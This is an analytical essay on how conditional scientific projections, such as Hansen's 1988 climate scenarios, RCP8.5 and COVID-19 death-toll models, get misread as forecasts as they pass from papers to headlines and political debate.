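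The researchers wrote on RealClimate in 2019 that the success of past models should increase confidence that current ones are right "for mostly the right reasons". Some of the oldest models add little to that confidence, because they matched the observed warming partly by luck. The count of 14 out of 17 also slightly overstates the evidence, because three of the projections came from one model and two from another.

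The IPCC's 1990 projection does well on this test. It already matched observations without the adjustment, though only because the uncertainties are wide. Its skill score of 0.63 implies that the projected rate of warming was off by a little over a third. The projected temperatures were too high because the forcing grew 55% faster than in the real world. The simulated climate was not too sensitive, since it warmed slightly too little for the forcing it had.

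### Why forcing grew more slowly

Most of the excess forcing in Hansen's Scenario B came from CFCs. Schmidt calculates that the overestimate of CFCs is almost as large as the whole excess. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before the Montreal Protocol, and assumed in A and B that CFCs would keep growing. In the 1980s, CFCs and related chemicals supplied about a quarter of each year's growth in greenhouse forcing, according to *Greenhouse Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons and Other Trace Gases* (Hansen, Lacis and Prather, 1989).

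Michaels was wrong to dismiss the CFC phase-out in the 1998 debate. According to Skeptical Science's *What do we learn from James Hansen's 1988 prediction?*, forcing grew at close to the Scenario C rate from 1988 to 1998, the decade he had chosen, mainly because of the Montreal Protocol. In testimony to the US Senate in 1989, Hansen had already credited consumers and Congress with reducing the growth of CFCs and so the future greenhouse effect.

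Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, nine months before Hansen testified, so his warning can't have caused it. It is therefore wrong to describe the gap between Scenario B and the observed warming as a success of climate policy. It is also fair to criticise Hansen for showing senators two scenarios in which CFCs kept growing when countries had already agreed to cut them. However, the treaty at first required only a partial cut, and later amendments added the full phase-out.

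Hansen's team also overestimated the growth of methane, but no policy explains its slowdown in the 1990s. In his 1998 testimony, Michaels cited research suggesting that methane was levelling off because natural processes were removing it about as fast as it entered the air. Methane levels stayed nearly flat for several years around 2000 and have been rising again since 2007. Scientists have also lowered their estimates of past methane levels since the 1980s, which accounts for part of the apparent error.

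The adjustment for forcing treats methane and CFCs alike, because a climate model responds to the gases in the air regardless of why they are there. But the reason matters when judging a no-intervention projection. The CFC error arose because people acted, so it doesn't show that Scenario B was wrong about a world without the Montreal Protocol. The methane error would have occurred even if nobody had acted, and to that extent the scenario was wrong. This made little difference to Scenario B's total forcing, since the overestimates of methane and nitrous oxide roughly offset other human influences that the team had left out.

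Some errors in forcing are also errors in natural science, because calculating forcing from emissions requires estimating how much of each gas will stay in the air and how strongly it will trap heat. Michaels cited findings that forests or oceans were absorbing carbon dioxide faster than expected, and that scientists had overestimated its direct warming effect. The implied transient climate response excludes both kinds of error, along with wrong guesses about emissions.

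Hausfather and colleagues argue that no one should expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. This is a good reason not to count wrong emissions assumptions as errors in the model. But a government planning sea walls in 1990 needed to know how much the world would warm, and a sound model with the wrong emissions could still project the wrong amount.

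## RCP8.5 and the label "business as usual"

In 1990 the IPCC gave the name "Business-as-Usual" to one scenario with a stated list of assumptions. In the 2010s many researchers gave the same label to RCP8.5, a scenario in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and the world warms by more than 4°C. In April 2026 the scientists who design such scenarios dropped emissions that high from their scenarios, calling them "implausible". A month later President Trump said the projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

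Trump was treating RCP8.5, a no-policy scenario, as a failed forecast. But many scientists had presented it as something close to a forecast, and some critics make the more serious charge that it was never a believable picture of a world without climate policy.

### The highest of four pathways

A climate model can't predict how much coal people will burn, so researchers have to supply it with future levels of greenhouse gases. For the IPCC's 2013 report they used four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, which ranges from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. According to Gavin Schmidt, the IPCC wanted the pathways to span the scenarios already in the literature. There was no time to build new scenarios, so climate modellers began with the gas levels, and other researchers were to supply matching accounts of society and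 the economy later.

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described the highest pathway as a baseline scenario with no specific target for limiting climate change. Most of its assumptions came from a scenario published in 2007. Population grows fast, incomes grow fairly slowly and technology improves modestly, so energy demand is high. A computer model called MESSAGE calculated the cheapest way to meet that demand, which included a lot of coal. Coal use grows about fivefold by the end of the century, according to *On the death of RCP8.5*, a blog post by the climate researchers Hausfather, Peters and Forster. Some critics put the increase at seven or eight times.

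RCP8.5 includes some environmental policy, but none to limit global warming. Riahi and colleagues assumed that countries would enforce their existing and planned air pollution laws until 2030 and reduce pollution further as they grew richer.

In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report these figures in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief. The scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, dates from 2017 and gave almost the same warming, 4.4°C.

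RCP8.5's emissions were at around the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios available at the time. Even without climate policy, some of those scenarios had emissions as low as RCP4.5's. The percentile shows how RCP8.5 compares with other published scenarios, not how likely it is, because modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to their likelihood.

A high-emissions future was easier to imagine in 2011 than it is now. Global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% over the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

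### How a baseline became the baseline

RCP8.5 is a projection that forcing will reach 8.5 watts per square metre if population grows fast, technology improves slowly, coal stays cheap and governments adopt no climate policy. Readers who remember only the last condition will mistake it for what happens without climate policy, or for a forecast of where the world is heading if they forget that condition too.

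The design of the set made the other conditions easy to forget. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and the energy researcher Justin Ritchie traced the history in a long 2021 paper. As Pielke (2026) summarises it in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, the other three pathways all included climate policy, so researchers who needed a future without any had only one to choose. Each pathway came from a different model with its own assumptions about population, the economy and technology, but the four names also make them look like points on a single scale. The designers had warned that the highest one "cannot be used as a no-climate-policy reference scenario for the other RCPs".

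According to Pielke, the US government's *Fourth National Climate Assessment* (2018) treated RCP8.5 as the reference and RCP4.5 as a success for climate policy. But part of the difference between those two pathways is unrelated to policy. Riahi and colleagues had already made a better comparison by keeping the population and economy of RCP8.5 and adding limits on emissions. They found it technically possible to bring forcing down to the levels of the other pathways.

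People who used the projections in practice also overlooked the no-policy condition. Schmidt, who has little patience with the scenario's critics, acknowledges that consultants and banks have used climate projections as if they were predictions. He adds that people planning for climate change have often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely outcome.

The designers may share some of the blame. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the RCPs, told Carbon Brief that it was "incorrect" to call RCP8.5 business as usual and that it had "never been a likely outcome". Pielke writes that the scenario's creators used the label themselves. Both could be right, since "business as usual" can mean either "no new policy" or "the most likely future", and a modeller could mean the first while readers understand the second.

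In 2021, Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, were still defending the label. They wrote that people had long described RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies, and that this "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*). RCP8.5 does exclude climate policies, but many countries had some by 2021, and anyone who took the label to mean the expected future would have been misled.

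According to Pielke, RCP8.5 made up about a third of all references to the RCPs in the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment, more than half in the 2018 US assessment and nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the oceans and ice. He also reports that researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day that used it in early 2020 and, with studies that used SSP5-8.5 included, about 30 a day by 2026. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, call the misuse of scenarios "pervasive and consequential" and compare it to a case in breast cancer research in which erroneous studies stayed in the literature and kept misleading scientists.

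These numbers show how popular RCP8.5 was, but not how often people misused it. Schmidt calls it "dumb and lazy" to treat every mention as a mark against the field, and he gives examples of sound uses. For its 2021 report, the IPCC averaged the results of many models when each reached 3°C or 4°C of warming, and enough models reached those levels only under SSP5-8.5. Researchers also ran models of the Greenland ice sheet under RCP8.5, and even then none of the simulated ice sheets melted as fast as the real one. A forcing that is too high may therefore give a more realistic result in a model that responds too weakly.

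Pielke agrees that extreme scenarios are useful for this kind of research. A study of what 4°C of warming would do to crops is still valid even if the world is unlikely to get that hot. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to tell farmers to expect those losses by 2090.

### The argument in 2020

In January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters published a comment in Nature against the label "business as usual" for RCP8.5. They urged people to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

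Shortly before, Hausfather and Ritchie had written that "business as usual" now meant about 3°C of warming. They used the phrase for the path the world was on, while many other researchers still used it for RCP8.5, which meant more than 4°C. Two scientists could therefore give business-as-usual figures more than a degree apart even if they agreed about the climate and the economy.

In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), the climate scientist Michael Mann objected to the Nature comment. He noted that a Wall Street Journal opinion article had relied heavily on Hausfather's earlier piece while dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts. His worry about how people will use the argument is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. Hausfather and Peters had also anticipated this concern, writing that their point "does not make climate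 action less urgent".

On RealClimate, Schmidt wrote that he was happy to stop using the term "business-as-usual", as the IPCC had already suggested, but that the change was "not very substantive". This is true for climate modellers, because renaming a scenario doesn't change the simulation's results. The label matters more to planners, who need to know whether 4.3°C is the expected outcome or an extreme one.

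The main defence of RCP8.5 came later that year from Christopher Schwalm and colleagues, in the journal PNAS. They added up the carbon dioxide people had emitted since 2005 and compared the total with each pathway. RCP8.5 was the closest of the four up to 2020, according to a summary by TABLE, a platform for research on food systems. They also argued that RCP8.5 would remain a good match until 2050 under current and stated policies.

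Comparing total emissions makes sense because warming depends mainly on the total, not on any one year's emissions. But a running total is slow to show a change in the trend of annual emissions. Annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened. According to McSweeney and colleagues, they have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. The total up to 2020 still included the earlier years of fast growth. A match up to 2050 would also be weak evidence about the later decades, when RCP8.5 assumes ever more coal use, including coal turned into vehicle fuel as oil runs out.

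The IPCC's next report, in 2021, attached no probabilities to its scenarios. One chapter did say, citing Hausfather and Peters, that the likelihood of scenarios such as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 was considered low given recent developments in the energy sector. The report still kept SSP5-8.5 as its highest scenario. Pielke attributes this partly to modellers wanting results they could compare with their earlier ones.

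### From the executive order to the president's post

In May 2025 the White House issued an executive order on "gold-standard science" that gave RCP8.5 as an example of how the previous administration had misled people. The order calls it a worst-case scenario based on "highly unlikely assumptions", such as burning more coal than the estimated recoverable reserves, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. This description is mostly fair. However, the order objects to agencies having used RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, and "higher" is an accurate label for it.

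In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven scenarios for the next IPCC report in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. The scenarios are designed for the seventh round of a project in which climate modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The highest has much lower emissions than SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have recently grown more slowly. The lowest scenarios have also changed, and none of them now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

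Van Vuuren and colleagues count a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible, and acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Pielke presented the news as an admission that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures", which is a stronger claim than van Vuuren and colleagues make.

On 16 May Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections were wrong. A year earlier, his own executive order had described RCP8.5 more accurately, as a worst case that people should not present as likely. Newspapers added to the confusion, with The Australian reporting that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". Pielke suspected that his own article was the source of Trump's post, and conceded that Trump "didn't get everything right".

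McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC had admitted nothing and that scenarios are not predictions. The IPCC said that it does not run models or own the scenarios in either the new paper or the IPCC's last report. This is formally correct, since a separate group of researchers designs the scenarios, but it understates the IPCC's role. The RCPs exist partly because the IPCC wanted them, and its reports gave RCP8.5 much of its prominence.

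Schmidt replied that nothing unusual had happened. Each round of climate modelling gets new scenarios because the old ones start from outdated emissions and policies. He thinks the real fault is that updating them takes about a decade, when it could be done every year if funders made it a priority.

Scenarios aren't predictions, and saying so is a good answer to Trump. It doesn't answer critics who say that RCP8.5 poorly described a world without climate policy, because a conditional claim can also be wrong. Hausfather was more forthcoming, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often interpreted RCP8.5 as business as usual.

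### The final scenarios

The scenarios in the April paper were provisional, and the final versions were lower still. In *The Retreat Continues*, Pielke (2026) calculates that fossil fuels emit 3,438 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 in the final High scenario, about a fifth less than in the draft and less than half as much as in SSP5-8.5.

The full data became public on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. The emissions in the table include land use, so they are a little higher than Pielke's.

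| Scenario | Climate policy | Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | None | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | None | 5,140 | 3.7°C |
| High | Current policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 continue, with no new ones | 2,814 | 2.9°C |

Hausfather calculates that the highest scenarios in the three previous IPCC assessments all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so this is the first large drop.

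The new set has no scenario without climate policy. High comes closest, but it starts from today's world, with its cheap solar panels and existing laws, and assumes that governments weaken or abandon those laws. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that it is neither "business-as-usual" nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios. They add that Medium, a current-policy scenario, is not a "most likely" one. Pielke expects some people to ignore the warning about High, which seems likely because people ignored the one about RCP8.5. Medium may be even easier to misread. It assumes that governments stop adding climate policies, but Hausfather thinks they will probably keep strengthening them, though he allows that they may also weaken them.

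Very high warming remains possible even with a lower ceiling on emissions, because scientists are still unsure how strongly the climate will respond. Hausfather calculates a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4°C for the High scenario, and the top of that range is about the same as the IPCC's 2013 best estimate for RCP8.5. Even Medium has a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100 and a one-in-four chance by 2150.

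### Averted or never plausible

Few experts now expect emissions to reach the levels in RCP8.5. They disagree about whether anyone deserves credit for this.

Chris Smith, who helped to write the April paper, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010, and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by bending the curve of emissions. Andrew King, who also helped to write it, argues in the University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* that RCP8.5 was dropped because climate action is starting to work. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about climate scenarios* (2026) also credits "real progress in global climate action". *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, gives climate policy less credit. It lists recent emissions and cheap renewable energy as reasons before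 it mentions climate policy, which it describes as still limited in scale.

Pielke replies in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* with a story about his son, who grew from five feet to six between the ages of 12 and 16. At that rate he would have been nine feet tall at 28. Pielke consulted a doctor, who recommended a balanced diet and plenty of rest. The boy stopped growing at 6 feet 2 inches, but nobody would say the diet kept him from reaching nine feet. Pielke's point is that a scenario has to be plausible on the evidence available when its designers make it. If RCP8.5 failed that test in 2011, later climate policy can't have made it implausible.

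His main evidence is a 2017 paper by Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* Coal lost ground to oil and gas for much of the twentieth century, yet it becomes dominant again in many scenarios. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi attribute this to "systematic errors in fossil production outlooks", as quoted in AEI's *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*. These outlooks start from estimates of all the coal in the ground and assume that mining companies will learn to extract increasing amounts of it cheaply. In RCP8.5 the cost of investing in coal keeps falling, while solar, wind and nuclear power stop getting cheaper. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi judged a fivefold increase in coal use "exceptionally unlikely".

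Pielke says RCP8.5 needs five times the world's proven coal reserves, and that this alone settles the matter. It doesn't quite settle it, because reserves are only the known deposits that companies can extract profitably with today's technology, and they grow when prices rise or mining methods improve. Van Vuuren and colleagues make this point about their own High scenario, which uses far more fossil fuel than estimated reserves but much less than the estimated total in the ground. Pielke sees this as a repeat of the old mistake.

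The assumption about solar power is harder to defend. According to Pielke, the cost of solar panels had been falling for decades, yet all four RCPs assumed that it would fall more slowly from then on. There was reason to doubt this in 2011, even without foreseeing the Paris Agreement. But government support had helped produce the trend. Hausfather and colleagues trace the trend through American research in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s and 2000s, and huge Chinese investment since then. A strict no-policy scenario should therefore have assumed that solar costs would fall somewhat more slowly than they had historically, but not nearly as slowly as RCP8.5 assumed.

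The timing also supports Pielke's argument. Coal's share of the world's energy began to fall around 2013, before the Paris Agreement, whereas in RCP8.5 it keeps rising. In a 2021 paper, Pielke, Matthew Burgess and others found that emissions had fallen below the baseline scenarios largely because incomes and carbon intensity (emissions per unit of economic output) had grown more slowly than projected. Slow economic growth is not a response to climate change, so this part of the gap would have existed anyway. The error resembles the overestimate of methane in Hansen's scenarios.

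But the comparison with a growing boy makes the question look easier than it was, because everyone knows roughly when people stop growing. In 2011 nobody knew when coal use would stop growing, and China had just shown how quickly it could rise. It was not absurd to think there was a small chance that coal use would keep growing for many decades, though it would have been absurd to make that the central estimate.

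Much of the quarrel comes from using "plausible" and "likely" interchangeably. Van Vuuren has said both that RCP8.5 was never likely and that it has become implausible. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, the energy analyst Michael Liebreich calls the second statement a "fig-leaf" because it lets people who clung to RCP8.5 claim that only recent events have ruled it out. He may be right about the motive, and van Vuuren is defending his own work, as Pielke points out. Still, the two statements are compatible. An outcome with a 5% chance is unlikely but plausible, and it becomes implausible if the chance drops to almost nothing.

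If that is what happened, climate action helped to remove a small risk of extreme emissions. That is valuable, but it is very different from preventing extreme emissions that the world was on course to produce.

### Measuring the progress

Pielke accuses prominent climate scientists of implying that policy has reduced expected warming from about 4.8°C to 2.7°C. He includes Hausfather among them and quotes him as saying that cheaper clean energy has changed which scenarios are plausible. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster explicitly reject that comparison. They think emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 may never have been particularly plausible, and that the world has also made real progress.

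To measure the progress, they needed an estimate of where the world would have gone without it. They took the average of the baseline scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's latest assessment, which gives about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The provisional Medium scenario gave 2.8°C. The progress is therefore:

3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7°C

Starting from RCP8.5, which reaches about 4.5°C in their comparison, gives a much larger figure:

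4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7°C

The extra degree comes from treating a scenario near the top of the baseline range as if it were the middle, not from anything people did. A better starting point removes nearly 60% of the apparent improvement.

The final Medium scenario is slightly warmer, at 2.9°C, which would reduce the progress to 0.6°C if the average baseline stayed the same. Hausfather still gave about 0.7°C in September, but the data are not good enough to draw much from the difference between the two figures.

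The starting point of 3.5°C is a bigger source of doubt. Pielke argues that the mistaken assumption of a return to coal affects the whole family of scenarios. If so, the average baseline is also too high. An average of 3.2°C, for example, would leave only 0.4°C of progress. Hausfather and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Many of the baselines in the database are more recent than RCP8.5, so they already include some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011. The average may therefore be too low for a world in which those costs had not fallen.

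Other estimates from before the Paris Agreement offer some reassurance. The International Energy Agency projected 3.5°C of warming, and Climate Action Tracker, which follows governments' climate policies, projected 3.6°C. By 2026, Climate Action Tracker's estimate under existing policies had fallen to 2.6°C. These groups may share some assumptions about coal, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

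Even if 0.7°C is correct, it reflects more than climate policy. It includes the effect of solar panel prices, which would have fallen somewhat without any concern about the climate. It also includes any errors in the baselines' assumptions about economic growth or coal. Hausfather and colleagues say that it is hard to isolate the effect of the Paris Agreement or any other single policy, and that the baseline is "inherently unknowable".

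## How the condition gets lost

The Imperial College death figures, the estimate of 1.4 million Ebola cases and RCP8.5 all came with stated conditions, which much of the public argument about them ignored. A few people cut the condition on purpose, but more often it disappears gradually as a figure passes from a technical paper to a summary, a press release, a headline and a speech, and eventually to someone who checks whether it came true. At most of these steps, people have an ordinary reason to leave the condition out.

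### The paper and its summary

Technical papers usually state the condition, but they may state it in full only once and then shorten it, as Report 9 by Ferguson's team does. Someone who reads only part of a paper may miss the condition.

Many authors also use "predict" for conditional results. This is normal in science, where a prediction can be anything a theory implies under given conditions. A physicist can predict that a stone dropped from 45 metres will land in about three seconds without expecting anyone to drop it. But in everyday speech, people who predict something usually mean that it will happen.

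The IPCC uses "prediction" for probable developments and "projection" for possible ones. Bray and von Storch (2009), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, surveyed climate scientists to see how many use the words this way. About 29% associated probable developments with projections, and about 20% associated possible developments with predictions. Bray (2013) repeated the questions and reported shares of 28% and 16% in a blog post of the same title.

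The 2013 survey also asked whether scientists who run a scenario through a climate model are more inclined to make a prediction or a projection. About 35% of respondents with up to five years' experience answered "prediction", compared with 15% of those with more than 15 years. That answer was also less common among scientists who had been involved with the IPCC (12%) than among those who had not (23%).

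These results are about vocabulary and don't show that a third of inexperienced climate scientists forget that their results depend on assumed emissions. In the comments on Bray's post, the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr. argued that a projection is just a "what if" prediction and that the separate term confuses people. Hans von Storch replied that terminology is a matter of agreement and that the IPCC's is clear. Either usage would work if everyone followed it, but a sizeable minority of scientists don't follow the IPCC's, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a result is conditional.

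Journalists may not find the condition in a usage guide either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Forward looking* explains that a projection bases future likelihoods on the present or the past, but most forecasts do that too.

The condition is more likely to be lost in a summary, because the writer has to cut something and a qualification looks easier to spare than a result. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) described its figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths as "estimated" in the full report but dropped the word in the summary. Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, attributed the omission to condensing 800 pages into something short and accessible.

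### One number out of a table

Press officers and journalists have to choose a number. Imperial's Report 9 contained dozens of projected death tolls for different policies, triggers and reproduction numbers. That many figures won't fit in a headline or a casual conversation, so people use one to represent them all.

That figure is often the one for no response, which modellers tend to present first because they compare every other scenario with it. It is also the largest figure, since any response that works reduces the harm, and it belongs to the scenario least likely to happen.

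The no-response figure may also be ready before the others. Modellers can calculate it once they know how the disease spreads and how deadly it is, but to model a policy they also need some idea of what the government might do. John Edmunds, who advised the British government on modelling, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government's modelling group was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". In early March 2020 he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable.

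Most people see only what the news media select. For *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, McCabe and Donnelly (2023) surveyed 706 UK residents in summer 2021, 504 of them from an online panel chosen to resemble the population. In the panel, 60% had learned of epidemic modelling through news programmes and 40% through newspapers, but only 17% through academic reports and papers.

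The condition can get lost even when it is in the title. In early April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, projected about 60,000 American deaths in the first wave of COVID-19. The heading on its website was "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". IHME assumed that every state would close its schools and non-essential businesses and order people to stay at home within a week. Many states did much less, and about 107,000 people had died by the end of May. The news site Vox complained that the model "keeps being wrong".

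Schroeder (2021) argues in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* that critics misread IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths. The projection assumed a nearly complete response, so the actual toll could not show that it was wrong. By treating the figure as a forecast, the public also missed its implication that anything short of the strictest measures would probably mean many more deaths. People dropped the condition from this reassuring figure just as they do from alarming no-intervention projections, which suggests that a taste for alarming numbers can't be the whole explanation.

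Schroeder's simplest explanation is that forecasts and conditional projections "look the same". Either can appear as a curve of deaths by date, and usually only the documentation explains which one a curve shows. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, added to the confusion when he answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast". Schroeder, who has worked with Murray, concedes that the institute could have explained its model better.

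### What ministers understood

A politician who wants a new policy has a reason to keep the condition, because the argument for the policy is that something terrible will happen unless the government acts. The condition is less useful once the government has acted. President Trump had dropped it by October 2020, when he wanted credit for the result.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers "failed to grasp the distinction between model-based forecasts and scenario modelling". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that people often took scenarios as predictions, although his colleagues had not presented them that way.

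The Inquiry's main example comes from autumn 2020, when modellers drafted a series of reasonable worst-case scenarios. The government used them to argue publicly for a second lockdown in England. On 2 November the Daily Mail reported that an "apocalyptic forecast" of 4,000 deaths a day could be five times too high. According to Edmunds, the press and some politicians then criticised the modellers heavily because reality did not match the "predictions".

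The UK government's own review of the modelling complains that many outlets focused on the most pessimistic of the scenarios produced by four groups. That may be true, but the review leaves out that the government itself used the scenarios to argue for a lockdown, which was bound to make planning figures sound like forecasts.

The newspaper also had a point. It said in its headline that the figure had "already been proved wrong" when the government revealed it, and the lockdown began only on 5 November. If the projected deaths were already too high by then, the lockdown can't have caused the difference, though local restrictions may have caused some of it.

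The Inquiry adds to the confusion by mixing up a reasonable worst case with a no-intervention projection. It defines a reasonable worst case as the worst that could realistically happen "if no countermeasures were put in place".

The modellers had tried hard to explain their work. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the government's modelling group, briefed journalists, often attended meetings of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce and arranged for two modellers to work there part-time. The group also wrote explanatory documents for ministers. The Inquiry concluded that the misunderstandings nevertheless lasted throughout the pandemic. It recommends a training module for decision-makers at the start of any future emergency. This may help, but the results of the earlier efforts are not encouraging.

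Ministers may have kept mistaking projections for forecasts partly because they wanted forecasts. Early in the pandemic, according to the UK government, officials framed their requests to modellers as if asking for predictions. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish Government's advisory group, told the Inquiry that governments often prefer "a single best prediction". That preference is sensible for some decisions but not others, and a minister may have to make both kinds in the same week. Schroeder points out that a hospital administrator buying ventilators needs to know how many patients will actually come. But a governor deciding whether to impose distancing needs conditional projections, because a forecast would have to include a guess about the governor's own decision.

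Much of the Inquiry's evidence on this point comes from scientists, who had an interest in blaming their audience. Their evidence is more convincing because Helen MacNamara, a senior civil servant, also testified that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. The finding does not show how often the confusion changed a decision.

### Revisions and later reviews

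When a government changes its policy, modellers publish a new figure based on it. People who forget that the two figures assume different policies think the experts have changed their minds, as many people did when Ferguson gave MPs the figure of 20,000 deaths. This can happen even if everyone quotes both numbers correctly.

Giving a projection as a bare number may damage trust if the projection later appears to reverse. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how different messages about COVID-19 science affected trust in it. Emphasising the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Downplaying it could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, but a later reversal in the projections could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science.

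A later experiment on acknowledging uncertainty had more encouraging results. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in two stages about COVID-19 vaccines. They found that acknowledging uncertainty at the first stage did little harm, and concluded that governments would be wise to communicate it.

Both studies are about uncertainty, which is different from a condition. A scientist could be almost certain how many people would die if nobody responded, yet have no idea whether anyone will respond. Kreps and Kriner's results are relevant because losing the condition makes reversals seem more common. A modeller who publishes figures for three successive policies may seem to have changed position twice.

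It is also unclear how much trust people lose when advice changes. In McCabe and Donnelly's panel, 44% said they trusted government advice more when it changed because of new scientific evidence, and only 13% said they trusted it less. But people may overestimate their own open-mindedness, and a figure for a new policy is not new scientific evidence.

Someone who reviews the projection years later can easily find the published figure and the official count, but may have trouble recognising the response. The disaster that didn't happen left no records, and people may never have connected the response with the warning. Few people who compare Hansen's Scenario B with the temperature record, for example, will think of a treaty to protect the ozone layer. People also forget the alternatives, which made it easier for Michaels to show Congress only one of Hansen's three scenarios ten years later.

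A condition can also go out of date while the wording stays the same, as "business as usual" did once countries adopted climate policies.

### Imagining the disaster

Some people may lose the condition even when they have just read it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on how imagining an outcome affects beliefs about its likelihood. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but did not predict a better season record.

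Some students in both experiments also had to explain the outcome they had imagined. Their answers were no different from those of students who had only imagined it, which suggests that picturing an event is enough to make it seem more likely. In a later book chapter, Reynolds and co-authors cite six studies with broadly similar results. In one of them, people imagined being arrested for a crime or winning a contest and then thought that event more likely to happen to them.

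If this effect also applies to published projections, a statement that 2.2 million people will die if nobody acts could make a disaster seem more likely even to readers who fully understand the condition. They will probably picture overcrowded hospitals and not the improbable inaction that would lead to them. But Carroll's experiments were small, one measure showed no effect, and guessing the winner of an election is very different from reading about an epidemic.

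*COVID-19 death toll predictions show that triggering counterfactual thinking deteriorates judgmental performance* reports a larger and more recent experiment, with 6,731 paid forecasts of the daily US death toll collected over 377 days from April 2020. Some participants first had to think about interventions that could have changed the toll. Their forecasts were more biased than the control group's and tended to be too low, possibly because they had anchored on the better outcomes they had just imagined. A no-intervention projection would presumably have the opposite effect and make people too pessimistic.

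No study seems to have measured directly how often people lose track of the condition attached to a published projection. McCabe and Donnelly did not ask people to distinguish projections from predictions, and they counted "prediction" among the words that made a respondent's description of modelling relevant. A suitable experiment would give some readers a news story that includes the condition and others the same story without it. A week later, the researchers would ask both groups what the scientists had claimed, and then whether a much lower death toll after a lockdown proved the scientists wrong.

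The belief that conditions often get lost rests mainly on cases that are well known because something went wrong. Projections that the public understood correctly attract little attention, so nobody can say what share of projections people misread.

### Who gains

Ordinary shortening could explain many of these mistakes, but people on every side of a dispute can also gain from leaving out the condition.

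Before the event, advocates of action gain by dropping the condition, because a disaster that is coming sounds more urgent than one that would come if nobody acted. Wood and colleagues argue that the presentation of British pandemic statistics tended to overplay the risk from COVID-19 and underplay the risks of the response. In climate research, calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" made its effects look like the default future.

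Officials can benefit from a no-intervention projection afterwards, when they want credit for saving lives. They may also replace its original condition with a more flattering one, as Trump did when he treated Imperial's projection of 2.2 million deaths as the toll without his administration's policies.

Opponents of a policy benefit when the warning behind it seems to have been wrong. If Hansen's forecast was an "astounding failure," as Michaels told Congress, lawmakers had less reason to listen to the next warning. Trump and the critics of Ferguson used Imperial's death figures for opposite purposes, but both needed people to believe that the scientists had expected that many deaths.

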